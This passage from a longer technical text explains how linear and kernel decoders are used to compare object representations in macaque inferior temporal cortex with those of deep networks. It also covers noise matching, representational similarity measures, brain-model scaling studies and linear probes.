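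With 1,568 training images and a smallest distance of 10 units, any width below about 2.6 is small enough to guarantee separation. This holds whatever the labels mean, even if they were assigned by coin toss. A wider Gaussian kernel can also separate any set of distinct points, but it may need very large coefficients and therefore a very large C. Perfect training accuracy with this kernel shows only that no two images with different labels produced identical responses.

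At the other extreme, a very wide Gaussian kernel is nearly linear. When σ is much larger than the distances between points, K(x, z) is approximately 1 − ‖x − z‖²/2σ². The SVM's coefficients cᵢ sum to zero, so every term that is the same for all training points cancels. This leaves Σᵢ cᵢ(xᵢ·z)/σ² plus a constant, which is a linear readout. (C has to grow in proportion to σ² to keep the regularisation the same, as with any change of units.) Varying σ can therefore take the decoder from a flat boundary to one that encloses each training point separately.

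Accuracy on new images is more informative than training accuracy, but its meaning also depends on the kernel. With unlimited training images and well-chosen settings, a Gaussian SVM approaches the best accuracy any decoder could achieve from the representation. With a few hundred images, it may do worse than a linear SVM, because a new image can be too far from all the training images for the kernel to be useful. Low accuracy from a Gaussian SVM therefore doesn't show that the class information is absent. If it beats the linear SVM on new images, though, the representation must contain some class information that the fitted linear SVM missed.

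### Reading out IT with linear and Gaussian SVMs

Hung, Kreiman and colleagues (2005), in *Fast Readout of Object Identity from Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex*, compared the two kinds of decoder on recordings from IT. Two macaques fixated a point while greyscale images of 77 objects appeared for 93 milliseconds each, separated by blanks of the same length. The objects came from eight predefined groups: toys, foods, human faces, monkey faces, hands and other body parts, vehicles, box outlines, and cats and dogs. The team recorded from 364 multi-unit sites, each capturing several neurons at once, and isolated 190 single neurons. They recorded the sites one after another and combined the responses as if they had been recorded simultaneously.

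For each site, the decoder received four spike counts, one for each 50-millisecond bin between 100 and 300 milliseconds after the object appeared. The main decoder was a linear SVM with C = 10, fitted one-versus-rest on 70% of the presentations of each object and tested on the other 30%.

| Task | Chance | 100 sites | 256 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of 8 groups | 12.5% | 81% | 94% |
| Which of 77 objects | 1.3% | 49% | 72% |

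Accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of sites, which suggests that many neurons share the information. The information also became available quickly. Using a single 12.5-millisecond bin that started 125 milliseconds after the object appeared, the decoder identified the correct group from 256 sites 70% of the time, although an average site fired only 0.18 spikes in that bin.

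These scores come from new presentations of objects that were already in the training set, which is the weakest level of generalisation. In a stricter test, the team trained the decoder on 70% of the objects and used it to classify the rest into groups. Accuracy was only slightly lower. In another stricter test, they recorded from 71 additional sites while showing each object at its standard size of 3.4 degrees, at half and double that size, and shifted sideways by 2 or 4 degrees. They trained a decoder on one of these five conditions and tested it on the other four. With 64 sites, group classification accuracy fell by less than 10%. An object shifted by 4 degrees no longer overlaps its old position, so the decoder can't have relied on light falling in the same place.

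A separately trained decoder could also recover the approximate size and position of the object from the same sites, regardless of which object appeared. This fits DiCarlo and Cox's view that IT flattens and aligns object manifolds instead of collapsing each one to a point.

The objects differed in brightness and contrast, and Hung and colleagues acknowledge that these simple properties partly predict an object's group. These cues remain when an object changes position, so the transfer test doesn't eliminate them. They would help less in telling 77 objects apart.

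*Ultra-fast Object Recognition from Few Spikes* (2005), a longer version of the work, compares four decoders: regularised least squares, Fisher's discriminant, a linear SVM and a Gaussian SVM with a width of 16. The more complex decoders performed much like the linear ones, and above 64 sites they were no better. Hung and colleagues conclude that a linear decoder was close to optimal. They had first tried many kernel settings on a small part of the data, so a single bad choice of width is unlikely to explain the result.

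The number of sites is a more serious complication. Ten presentations of each object give 539 training responses. With 64 sites, each response has 256 numbers, so there are about twice as many responses as dimensions, and at that ratio a hyperplane can produce half of all possible labellings. With 256 sites, each response has 1,024 numbers, and a hyperplane can produce every labelling if the responses are in general position. The linear decoder was therefore already flexible enough to fit the training responses. A curved boundary might still have generalised better, but it didn't. This tie is weaker evidence about the shape of IT's code than it would be with thousands of images.

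As a control, Hung and colleagues assigned objects to groups at random, and accuracy fell substantially. If the decoder's flexibility alone explained its success, the decoder should have separated random groups about as well as it separated faces and vehicles.

### What the failure on simulated V1 proves

DiCarlo and Cox cite Hung and colleagues for the claim that the same decoders fail on a simulated V1 population. Hung and colleagues describe a narrower check. In a model of the ventral stream, they found that the simple-cell units, which correspond to V1, did not tolerate changes in size and position, while the units that feed the model's IT stage did. Their description gives no decoding accuracy for either set of units.

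Even if a linear decoder trained at one position clearly fails at another, that wouldn't show that V1 encodes objects in a curved format. A V1 neuron responds to a small patch of the visual field. When a face moves 4 degrees, the neurons that responded to it during training return to their background rate, and other neurons respond instead. The training data contain no information about how these other neurons respond to faces or cars. A Gaussian kernel has the same problem as a linear one, because the shifted face is about as far from the trained faces as from the trained cars.

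Hung and colleagues accept that V1 could distinguish the objects at a fixed position. The contrast with IT therefore concerns tolerance to shifts in position. After a shift, IT responses to an object stay similar enough for the same boundary to work, but the model V1 responses don't. Testing whether the objects are linearly separable in V1 would require a decoder trained at every position. Using equal numbers of neurons also puts V1 at a disadvantage, because a couple of hundred V1 neurons cover much less of the image than a couple of hundred IT neurons.

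### Less information in a better format

Two studies measured the amount of information and its format separately and found that the two did not change together. In one, Tafazoli and colleagues found that linear decoders recovered a larger share of single-neuron object information in rat area LL than in V1. They also measured each neuron's total visual information by how well its spike count distinguished all 230 images (23 views of ten objects). The median fell from about 0.12 bits in V1 to 0.06 bits in LL. Nearly all the loss was information about brightness. For pairs of objects with similar brightness, the information per neuron about which object was present, regardless of view, roughly doubled.

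A rise in object information per neuron doesn't mean that LL creates information. LL has only about 2% of V1's surface area, so it could hold less object information in total than V1 even if each of its neurons holds more. It also receives direct connections from V1 and the thalamus that bypass the areas in between.

The team then fitted linear decoders to populations of 96 neurons, using three pairs of objects. The decoders were about 76% accurate with LL populations, compared with about 68% for LI, 66% for V1 and 59% for LM. To check whether the decoders could separate any two sets of images, the team mixed the views so that each "class" contained half the views of each object. Accuracy was then barely above 50% in every area. LL's advantage was therefore specific to grouping views of the same object.

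They also tried to hold the amount of information constant. Since an LL neuron has about twice as much view-independent object information as a V1 neuron, they compared 48 neurons from LL with 96 from each of the other areas. LL still outperformed the others in every comparison but one. This supports the idea that the format of the information matters as well as the amount, though doubling the number of neurons doubles the information only if the neurons aren't redundant.

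In the other study, a monkey has to decide whether the image on the screen matches the target it is looking for. This problem has the same structure as the four labelled points. With two images, A and B, the matches are "see A, seek A" and "see B, seek B", and the mismatches are "see A, seek B" and "see B, seek A". Suppose each neuron adds a visual signal to a memory signal. Any weighted sum of the responses then has the same total over the two matches as over the two mismatches, so it can't be above a threshold for both matches and below it for both mismatches. A linear readout must therefore fail, although a decoder with a product term could succeed.

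The doctoral dissertation *The Neural Mechanisms Underlying Visual Target Search* reports recordings from IT and from perirhinal cortex, which receives input from IT, during such a task. The two areas had equal amounts of information about whether the image matched the target, but the information was more linearly separable in perirhinal cortex. Because the totals were equal, this is cleaner evidence than the rat study that only the format changed. It suggests that perirhinal cortex untangles the information it receives from IT.

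The difference is one of degree. Roth and Rust (2018), in *Inferotemporal cortex multiplexes behaviorally-relevant target match signals and visual representations*, recorded from IT while two monkeys searched for objects that varied in position, size and background. They found a linearly separable match signal in IT itself, and it reflected the monkeys' confusions. IT neurons therefore can't only be adding the two signals, as in the example above. The signals have already been partly combined by that stage, or the result of combining them reaches IT through feedback.

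### Accuracy as a function of complexity

Linear and flexible kernels are two points on a continuous scale of boundary complexity, and kernel analysis measures a representation across the whole scale. Cadieu and colleagues developed a version of kernel analysis because the complexity of the boundary that a fixed decoder learns varies with the training set.

The method replaces the SVM with kernel ridge regression, which is least squares with a kernel and an L2 penalty. For labels yᵢ of +1 and −1, it finds the function f that minimises

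Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² + λ‖f‖², where f(z) = Σᵢ cᵢ K(xᵢ, z).

Here ‖f‖² is the kernel version of the squared weights, and λ is the price for making them large. A large λ has the same effect as a small C in an SVM. If **K** is the table of kernel values between all pairs of images, and **I** is the identity matrix, the solution is

c = (**K** + λ**I**)⁻¹y.

The next step is to remove one image, refit, predict the missing label, and repeat for every image. Fortunately nobody needs to refit thousands of times, because the error on image i when it is left out is

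eᵢ = cᵢ / [(**K** + λ**I**)⁻¹]ᵢᵢ.

The mean of these squared errors, divided by the variance of the labels, is the leave-one-out error, looe(λ). Cadieu and colleagues plot

precision = 1 − looe(λ) against complexity = 1/λ.

Precision is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 at chance. It can be slightly negative if the predictions are worse than always guessing the average label.

The four labelled points show how this works and why the kernel's width matters. With one image at each corner, a narrow Gaussian kernel fits all four labels, but when one corner is missing, its label can't be inferred from the other three. Precision is then zero or below, so memorising doesn't count as success. The table gives the precision for two kernel widths when ten images produce identical responses at each corner.

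| Complexity, 1/λ | Narrow kernel, σ = 0.5 | Wide kernel, σ = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.72 | −0.03 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The representation is the same in both columns, but someone who used only the wide kernel would conclude that separating the classes takes about a hundred times more complexity. Multiplying all the responses by eight would turn the second column into the first, so with a fixed width the curve depends on the units of measurement. An experimenter can avoid this by trying many widths and keeping the one with the lowest leave-one-out error.

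The best kernel width depends on λ, so the width has to be chosen again at each value. When λ is large, the penalty shrinks every coefficient, and a prediction can be large only if many images contribute to it, which generally favours a wide kernel. When λ is small, a narrower kernel can follow finer detail. The best width at a given λ also differs between representations, so a fixed width would put some at a greater disadvantage than others.

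A curve of precision against decoder complexity can show differences between representations that a single accuracy would miss. For example, one representation might reach a precision of 0.6 at low complexity and stay there, while another starts at 0.1 and climbs to 0.8. The second has more usable information, but a simpler decoder can extract what the first has. If only one decoder were used, its regularisation would determine which representation ranked higher. If precision levels off or drops at high complexity, there may be too few images to support a more complex boundary.

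But high precision at low complexity doesn't mean that the classes are linearly separable. In the table, the narrow kernel reaches 0.72 at the lowest complexity on a problem that no line can solve. A linear kernel would stay below zero for every λ. When the kernel width can vary, 1/λ measures how large the function has to be rather than how curved its boundary is, and tight clusters give high precision wherever they lie. Cadieu and colleagues repeated their comparison of IT and deep networks with linear classifiers, which directly test how well a flat boundary separates the classes.

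Leaving out one image at a time is also a fairly lenient test, because 39 other images of the same object remain in the training set. Even so, a V1-like model barely rose above zero precision at any complexity. People can recognise the objects, so the images contain the category information, and a V1 model with enough filters should preserve most of it, but a classifier with a flexible kernel and 1,960 images still couldn't extract it. So in practice, even a Gaussian kernel tests for information that is reasonably close to explicit.

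### Should the decoder be linear?

DiCarlo and Cox favour a linear decoder because a single neuron could implement it and because it can't do the untangling itself. Hung and colleagues propose that neurons in prefrontal cortex could read about a hundred IT neurons through one set of synapses to categorise an object and through another set to identify it. In support, they found that sites that were good for one task tended to be good for the other (correlation 0.54). If a new task needs only new weights, a monkey could learn it without any change in IT.

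A weakness of the biological argument is that the brain continues processing beyond the first synapse after IT. Perirhinal cortex apparently performs a further nonlinear step on IT's output, so a linear readout of IT can underestimate what the animal can do with IT's information. In *Neural Quadratic Discriminant Analysis*, Pagan, Simoncelli and Rust build a nonlinear decoder from the kind of computation used in models of V1. Cortex seems to perform such computations at its first visual stage, so it is hard to argue that later areas could not.

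A quadratic decoder can do much better than a linear one when classes differ in the spread of their responses rather than the average. Suppose every neuron has a mean response of zero (relative to its background rate) for both classes, with a standard deviation of 3 for class A and 1 for class B. If the neurons are independent, any weighted sum of their responses also has a mean of zero for both classes and a standard deviation three times as large for A as for B. The best linear decoder therefore gets about 62% right, whether it uses one neuron or a thousand. A quadratic decoder that adds up the squared responses of ten neurons gets 99% right. An experimenter who tried only a linear SVM would conclude that the area carried little information about the classes.

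Defenders of the linear decoder can reply that allowing nonlinear stages in the decoder would undermine comparisons between areas. If a decoder of IT may include one V1-like stage, a decoder of the retina could include several. Any limit on the decoder is partly a convention, but the linear limit is also a hypothesis about the next stage of processing. An experimenter who knows that the next stage squares its inputs should use a quadratic decoder instead.

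Fitting a linear and a nonlinear decoder to the same training images avoids much of the dispute. The difference in their performance on new images estimates how much of the learnable information a linear readout misses, which is what the two sides disagree about. A linear decoder can still be complex, as in Hung and colleagues' experiment, where each response consisted of 1,024 numbers. Both kinds of decoder need controls with arbitrary groups of images.

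### The same dispute about language models

Researchers who study language models use similar decoders, called *probes*, to predict properties such as a word's part of speech from a network's features. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and trained probes to predict it. A probe can solve this control task only by memorising the labels. They recommend probes with high *selectivity*, meaning much higher accuracy on the real task than on the control task. Small neural-network probes scored about as well as linear ones on parts of speech but were far less selective.

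Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, recommend the opposite, using the most accurate probe available, however complex, because it gives the tightest estimate of the information in the features. They also point out that a network computes its features from the sentence, so the features can't contain more information about the grammar than the sentence does. On this view, the amount of information can't explain why some features are more useful than others. The two recommendations conflict only if both probes are meant to measure the same thing. Pimentel and colleagues are estimating all the information in the features, while Hewitt and Liang's controls help to show what the network has made easy to extract.

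A single weighted sum doesn't capture some features of language models. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. Whether a linear probe can separate two groups of months on such a circle depends on the grouping. If the twelve months are evenly spaced, a line can separate June, July and August from the rest, but not the odd-numbered months from the even-numbered ones, because each of those sets forms a hexagon around the same centre.

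## Comparing the readout of a brain area with that of a deep network

An experimenter can fit the same linear SVM to recordings from IT and to the features of a deep network, but the two scores are not directly comparable. The recordings are noisy and cover only a tiny fraction of the neurons in IT, whereas the experimenter can read every feature of the network exactly.

Deep networks had just overtaken older methods of labelling photographs when Cadieu, Hong and colleagues at MIT proposed a way to compare representations in brains and machines. Their 2013 paper, *The Neural Representation Benchmark and its Evaluation on Brain and Machine*, reported the first learning algorithm to exceed their estimate of IT's performance. In 2014, Cadieu and colleagues published a fuller comparison, in which they handicapped the networks to match the limits of the recordings.

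### Recordings, networks and decoder

The group's 1,960 images show 49 computer-generated animals, cars, chairs, faces, fruits, planes and tables. An object can appear anywhere across the width of the image and at any angle, and its size varies by a factor of four.

Two macaques with implanted electrode arrays fixated a dot while each image appeared for 100 milliseconds. The team recorded from 168 multi-unit sites in IT and 128 in V4. For each site, they counted the spikes between 70 and 170 milliseconds after the image appeared, subtracted the background rate and divided by the site's standard deviation across images. They then averaged the results over 47 presentations of each image. They also isolated single neurons and kept the 40 most consistent ones in each area, for which they had six presentations of each image.

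The three deep networks were AlexNet, a similar 2013 network by Zeiler and Fergus, and the MIT group's own HMO. The first two have 4,096 features in the layer that Cadieu and colleagues used, and HMO has 1,250. For comparison, the team added simple models of V1 and V2, and HMAX, an older model of the whole ventral stream. Nobody had used the 1,960 images to develop any of these models.

Cadieu and colleagues used a linear SVM decoder with the squared hinge loss and an L2 penalty, fitted one-versus-rest. They trained it on a random 80% of the images and tested it on the other 20%. They chose C by three-fold cross-validation within the training images, then refitted the SVM on all the training images. They repeated this for ten random splits, the same ten for every representation. With seven equally common categories, chance accuracy is 14.3%. They also ran the kernel analysis described earlier,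 which plots precision against decoder complexity.

### Matching the number of features and the noise

Suppose that every neuron and every network feature is equally informative, with a d′ of 0.2 between two classes and independent variability. With 80 units, d′ is 0.2 × √80, or 1.8, and the best linear readout is 81% accurate. With 4,096 units, d′ is 12.8 and the readout makes essentially no errors. An experimenter who compared 80 neurons with a complete network layer of 4,096 features would conclude that the network was far better, although the individual units are equally informative. Recording noise would widen the gap. If it doubled the variance of the 80 neurons' responses, their accuracy would fall to 74%.

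Cadieu and colleagues compared 80 multi-unit sites with 80 features from each model, and 40 single neurons with 40 features. They couldn't remove the noise from the recordings, so they added noise to the models.

They first scaled the responses to single presentations so that their total variance was 1. For each site, they then fitted a straight line relating the average response to an image, μ, to the spread of the responses across presentations, σ. Averaging the lines over sites gave one rule,

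σ = aμ + b.

A neuron's responses usually vary more when it fires more, so a is positive. Next, they scaled each model's features so that their variance after adding noise would match that of the averaged recordings. Finally, they replaced each feature value s with

ŝ = s + ε, where ε is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance (as + b)²/T.

T is the number of presentations averaged. Cadieu and colleagues call aμ + b the variance of the response, but their formula squares it, so it functions as a standard deviation. The last two columns of the table follow from their values of a, b and T.

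| Recordings | a | b | T | Noise standard deviation at s = 0 | At s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-unit sites | 0.14 | 0.92 | 47 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Single neurons | 0.76 | 0.71 | 6 | 0.29 | 0.60 |

At a feature value of 1, a network therefore receives about four times as much noise in the single-neuron comparison as in the multi-unit one. This is partly because single neurons are more variable and partly because the team averaged over fewer presentations.

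Before the corrections, the best models reached a kernel-analysis precision above 0.5, using all their features and no added noise. No model exceeded 0.35 when limited to 80 features with multi-unit noise added. The images and networks were the same in both cases, so the whole drop comes from the limits of the recordings.

### Which networks matched IT

Without corrections, the Zeiler and Fergus network had the highest precision at every level of complexity, followed by AlexNet and then HMO. HMAX was only slightly above chance, and the V1 and V2 models were barely above zero. The table compares the deep networks with IT after the team matched sample size and noise.

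| Recordings | Better than IT | Level with IT | Worse than IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 multi-unit sites | None | Zeiler and Fergus | AlexNet, HMO |
| 40 single neurons | Zeiler and Fergus; AlexNet, slightly | None | HMO |

The multi-unit sites in V4 did worse than those in IT and all three deep networks. The linear SVM gave much the same ranking as kernel analysis, and only the Zeiler and Fergus network matched the multi-unit IT sample. The ranking therefore also holds for linear decision boundaries, which kernel analysis alone could not show.

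The ranking was stable between 10 and 160 multi-unit sites, so it doesn't depend on the choice of 80. But 160 is nearly all the sites the team had, and a comparison with thousands of sites could turn out differently.

Whether the networks match or exceed IT depends on what counts as one unit. Cadieu and colleagues estimate that a multi-unit site pools the spikes of four or five neurons, so 80 sites represent 320 to 400 neurons. With six presentations for each kind of recording, multi-unit sites did better than the same number of single neurons. When they matched the estimated number of neurons instead, the two kinds of recording did about equally well, though the most consistent single neurons did better than the multi-unit sites. They suggest that pooling might help by averaging out noise and variation irrelevant to the category. Nobody knows how many neurons one network feature should correspond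 to, so comparing equal numbers of features and neural units is a convention.

Another way to compare a network with a brain area fairly is to match their accuracy on one set of images and then compare them on another, as Gusti Bagus and colleagues did with different image styles. This method avoids deciding what counts as a unit, but it can only show how well the two representations generalise, because it makes their accuracy on the first set equal.

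### Objections to the comparison

The random splits put about 32 of each object's 40 images in the training set and the rest in the test set, so the SVM is never tested on an object that was absent from training. Cadieu and colleagues could have run a stricter test by training the SVM on the original 49 objects and testing it on seven new ones, one from each category. They had already recorded responses to 280 images of these new objects to select their single neurons. However, seven objects are too few to rank representations that differ by a few percentage points.

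The added noise probably handicaps the networks too much. The team checked the noise model on the IT recordings, and performance fell faster when they added artificial noise than when they averaged over the corresponding number of real presentations. Some of this difference comes from the check itself, because the team added the noise to averages that already contained the noise of 47 presentations. A fairer check for T presentations would add only the missing noise, with variance (aμ + b)²(1/T − 1/47). At T = 5 the excess is about 11% of the added noise variance, so it may not explain the whole effect. If the networks were over-penalised, the Zeiler and Fergus network may have been better than the multi-unit IT sample.

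The networks had also learned from far more labelled images than any animal sees. AlexNet was trained on about 15 million images in 22,000 categories, while the macaques had little or no real-world experience of several of the seven test categories. Their finished representations can still be compared, but the result is little evidence about how they were learned. Raugel, Seitzer and colleagues argue that deep networks and the brain may have similar representational content but probably acquire it by fundamentally different mechanisms.

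The results depend at least as much on the choice of images as on the choice of networks. When objects vary less in position, size and angle, even the V1 and V2 models do well, and the differences between models disappear. Cadieu and colleagues deliberately made the variation large enough for simple models to fail, but their images leave out occlusion by other objects and changes in lighting and texture, so a network that matches IT on these images might do worse than IT on partly hidden objects.

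Cadieu and colleagues also measured human accuracy on the task, using online workers who saw each image for 100 milliseconds and then clicked on one of seven category pictures. The workers averaged 85%, while a deep network without the handicaps scored 77% with the linear SVM. The SVM had trained on 1,568 of the images with their correct labels, and the workers had no such training. Cadieu and colleagues infer that people were better, since training would probably have raised the human score. That inference is reasonable for the networks of the time, but the eight-point difference is not a good estimate of the gap. The human score reflects the whole process from seeing the image to clicking on a category, while the network's score reflects one linear readout of one layer, and another readout might have done better.

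### Equal accuracy, different responses

Two representations can support equally accurate decoding and still have little else in common. To test how similar the networks were to IT, Cadieu and colleagues predicted the response of each IT site to each image from a weighted sum of network features. They fitted the weights by ridge regression on 80% of the images, tested them on the rest, and corrected for noise in the recordings. The Zeiler and Fergus network, which had matched IT in decoding, failed to capture more than 40% of the variance that a perfect model could have explained.

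V4 was much worse than IT and the deep networks at separating the categories, but it predicted the responses of IT sites about as well as the networks did.

For example, suppose that an object's category accounts for 20% of the variance in an IT site's responses, and its size, which is unrelated to category, accounts for the other 80%. A representation that contains only category supports perfect decoding but explains 20% of the site's variance. One that contains only size explains 80% of the variance but supports decoding only at chance. Decoding accuracy depends on the variation between categories, even when it is small, whereas the variance explained by regression depends mostly on the features that drive most of the site's response.

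V4 and the networks also differed in which IT sites they predicted well. Across sites, the variance explained by the Zeiler and Fergus network correlated at 0.96 with that explained by AlexNet, but only at 0.48 with that explained by V4. V4 may therefore capture something about IT that the networks lack, possibly activity that spreads through the visual cortex independently of the image. Such activity would help V4 predict IT but would carry no information about the object.

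Cadieu and colleagues added a third test. For each representation, they averaged the responses to each of the 49 objects and tabulated how dissimilar every pair of averages was. The tables for AlexNet and the Zeiler and Fergus network resembled IT's more closely than V4's did, but less closely than two halves of the IT sample resembled each other. When the team instead built the tables from IT responses predicted from the networks' features, both networks matched IT as closely as the two halves matched each other. Reweighted features can thus have the same geometry as IT at the level of whole objects, even though they miss much of the variation between individual images.

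### Identical answers from different features

Two systems can give the same answer to every image and still have different representations. Dong, Liu and Hu (2020), in *Non-uniqueness Phenomenon of Object Representation in Modeling IT Cortex*, count two representations as equivalent if a linear transformation turns one into the other. They consider a network that gives each image one score per category and picks the category with the highest score. If its scores are 1, 2 and 4, and a second network produces their squares, 1, 4 and 16, both networks pick the third category. Any other increasing function would also keep the highest score highest, so the two networks would always agree.

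In each network, the scores are a linear function of the features in the layer below. If the two networks' features were linearly related, the second network's scores would also be a linear function of the first network's features. But those scores are a nonlinear function of the first network's features, so the two sets of features can't be linearly related. Dong and colleagues then use a general theorem about neural networks to show that some network can approximate the second set of scores. More training images can't remove this ambiguity as long as classification accuracy is the only goal.

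The argument shows only that such a network exists, and training might never find it. The argument also works only with more images than features, because with 4,096 features and 1,960 images in general position, a linear transformation can exactly turn any representation into any other. Finally, it assumes that the final readout is linear.

Dong and colleagues tested how different the features are in practice by training pairs of networks with the same design from different random starting points. The two networks in each pair were about equally accurate. On a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, a linear map from one network's features explained 63% to 88% of the variance of the other's, depending on the design. With a hundred categories, it explained 54% to 66%. When they trained the second network to distort the scores of the first, the figure for one design fell to 51%.

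If two copies of one network can't fully predict each other, we shouldn't expect a model of the brain to completely close the 40% gap between the Zeiler and Fergus network and IT. The percentages aren't directly comparable, though, because Dong and colleagues used smaller networks and different images.

### Similarity measures as averages over many readouts

Researchers often compare representations with a single similarity score instead of a decoder. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) showed that several of these scores are averages over decoding tasks.

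Let X be a table of responses with one row for each of M images and one column for each neuron, after subtracting each column's mean. A task assigns a target value to each image, such as +1 for cars and −1 for faces, and z is the list of these values. For a family of regularised linear readouts that includes ridge regression, the best readout gives the images the scores **K**ₓz, where

**K**ₓ = (1/M) X G⁻¹ Xᵀ

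and the matrix G expresses the penalty on the weights. A second representation, Y, gives the scores **K**ᵧz. Multiplying the two scores for each image and adding up the products measures how well the readouts agree on this task. If the targets are random, with unit variance and no correlation between images, the average agreement over tasks is

Tr(**K**ₓ**K**ᵧ),

the sum of the diagonal entries of the product.

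The penalty determines which similarity measure results. If the penalty is on the squared weights alone, dividing the average agreement by its value for identical representations gives *centred kernel alignment* (CKA), a popular similarity score between 0 and 1. If the penalty is on the variance of the readout's output, the result is the mean squared correlation from *canonical correlation analysis* (CCA), which is unchanged by any invertible linear transformation of the features. The two measures differ much as an SVM fitted to raw responses differs from one fitted to whitened responses.

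Because these scores average over random tasks, they can be high even when two representations differ on the task of interest. Suppose representation X consists of an object's size, with variance 9, and its category, with variance 1. Representation Y consists of the same size signal and the image's brightness, also with variance 1, and all three properties are uncorrelated. CKA is then 81/82, or about 0.99, though a linear readout identifies the category perfectly from X and only at chance from Y. The CCA score is 0.5, because CCA gives size and category equal weight. To compare two representations on cars and faces, an experimenter can set z to the actual labels and compute the agreement for that task alone.

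Harvey and colleagues also studied the *Procrustes distance*, the mismatch that remains after rotating and reflecting one set of responses to fit the other as closely as possible. If this distance is small for suitably normalised responses, the best readouts must agree closely on average. The reverse doesn't always hold, because two representations can have very different shapes and still support similar readouts on average if the differences between **K**ₓ and **K**ᵧ are spread over many dimensions. A high Procrustes similarity is therefore stronger evidence that two representations are alike than similar decoding is. The theory covers readouts fitted to numerical targets, and Harvey and colleagues leave its extension to SVMs for future work.

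### Brain-model comparisons in 2025 and 2026

*Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation* (Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte, 2014) compared 37 models with human and monkey IT and found that those that recognised objects better also seemed to resemble IT more. Larger surveys have since found that this relationship levels off. *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (Gokce and Schrimpf, 2024) tested more than 600 networks and found that their match to behaviour kept improving with scale, while their match to neural responses levelled off.

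In a follow-up, *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026) found the same plateau in eight datasets, including electrode recordings from macaques and three kinds of measurement from humans. Different network designs also converged on similar scores as training increased. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict* similarly reports that all the architectures predicted human IT equally well after training and fitting.

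A network's accuracy and its resemblance to the brain can move in opposite directions. When Gokce and colleagues trained a network further on a mixture of object labels and neural data, its average correlation with brain responses rose from 0.529 to 0.535, while its accuracy at classifying objects fell from 78.3% to 76.9%. Both changes are small, but the same trade-off appeared in all five networks they tested.

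The biggest improvement came from using more images to fit the map from network features to brain responses. This suggests that the 2014 map missed 40% of the variance partly because it had only 1,568 training images to fit up to 4,096 weights per site. In the largest set of macaque recordings, with more than 22,000 images, a linear map reached a noise-corrected correlation of 0.80, or about 64% of the explainable variance. A more flexible map reached 0.85, or about 72%. A substantial part of the responses remains unexplained, although these figures also include earlier visual areas and are not directly comparable with the 2014 result.

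All of these studies predict the brain from the network. In *Reverse Predictivity*, Muzellec and Kar (2025) also found that IT responses predict network features much less well than the features predict IT responses. Between two monkeys, prediction works equally well in both directions. In York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), Kar thinks that networks solve visual tasks partly with internal strategies that the brain may not use.

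Some asymmetry would appear even if the network contained everything in IT, because the network has more features than there are recorded IT sites. Suppose a layer has 1,000 uncorrelated features with equal variance, and each of 168 IT sites is a weighted sum of them. The layer can predict every site perfectly, but the sites can explain at most 168/1,000, or about 17%, of the features' variance. A comparison between two monkeys with similar numbers of sites doesn't have this problem.

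Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026), in *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, provide evidence that dimension matters. They trained networks to concentrate their variance in fewer directions, without using neural data. The variance in network features that 168 IT sites could explain rose from 12% to 29%, but the networks predicted the sites somewhat less accurately. Dimension is unlikely to explain all of the asymmetry, since much of it remained and some of the reduction came with this loss of accuracy.

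The comparison also depends on the time window, because a match early in the response may not extend to the rest of it. Cadieu and colleagues counted spikes up to 170 milliseconds after the image appeared. *Better, But Not Sufficient* (2026) reports recordings from 131 IT sites while two monkeys watched 300-millisecond videos. Networks that process single images predicted the responses between about 90 and 180 milliseconds fairly well, but did markedly worse between 480 and 570 milliseconds. Networks trained on video predicted the late responses of some neurons better.

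Researchers also disagree about how good a match has to be. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) proposes that a model should match both behaviour and internal responses, and that its responses should differ from an animal's by no more than two animals' responses differ from each other. This target is more sensible than perfect prediction and more demanding than equal decoding accuracy, which the Zeiler and Fergus network achieved in 2014.

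### A procedure for a fair comparison

1. Choose images on which raw pixels and a V1 model do badly, and keep every image of some objects out of the training set. Use the same training and test images for the brain area and the network.
2. Fix the time window for counting spikes in advance, and repeat the analysis in a later window.
3. Draw many random subsets of sites and features, and plot accuracy against their number. Report whether a site is a single neuron or a pooled recording.
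4. Add noise to the network to match the recordings. Check the noise model by degrading the neural data to a smaller number of presentations and comparing the result with real averages over that number.
5. Standardise both representations using the training images only. Tune C separately for each one, over the same wide range, after matching the numbers and the noise.
6. Compare the two decoders image by image, and estimate the uncertainty of the difference by resampling whole objects. Two decoders that are each 80% accurate may disagree on as many as 40% of the images.
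7. To claim that the representations themselves are alike, predict each from the other with equal numbers of units, and use the prediction between two animals as the standard.

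## Ranking learned image features by a linear classifier

Machine-learning researchers mostly use linear readouts to compare networks. They freeze the weights of a trained network (the *encoder*), compute its features for a set of labelled images, and fit a linear classifier, or *probe*, to those features. The encoder whose probe classifies the most test images correctly ranks first. The ranking also depends on which features the experimenter reads and how they fit the probe.

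### From linear SVMs to logistic probes

Razavian, Azizpour and colleagues (2014), in *CNN Features off-the-shelf*, tested whether features learned for one task would serve for others. They used OverFeat, a network trained on 1.2 million photographs from ImageNet, a collection labelled with 1,000 classes. They took 4,096 features from one of its last layers, scaled each image's features to unit length, and fitted linear SVMs with the ordinary hinge loss. On Pascal VOC 2007, about 10,000 photographs with 20 kinds of object, the SVMs reached a mean average precision of 73.9%, compared with 71.1% for the best of three earlier systems. (Average precision is high when the classifier ranks the images that contain an object above those that don't.)

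On 67 kinds of indoor scene, the SVM reached 58.4% accuracy, below the 64.0% of the best system without deep features. When the team added cropped and rotated copies of the training images and applied a power transform to each feature, accuracy rose to 69.0%. The network was the same both times, so changing how they used its features was enough to put it ahead of the older system.

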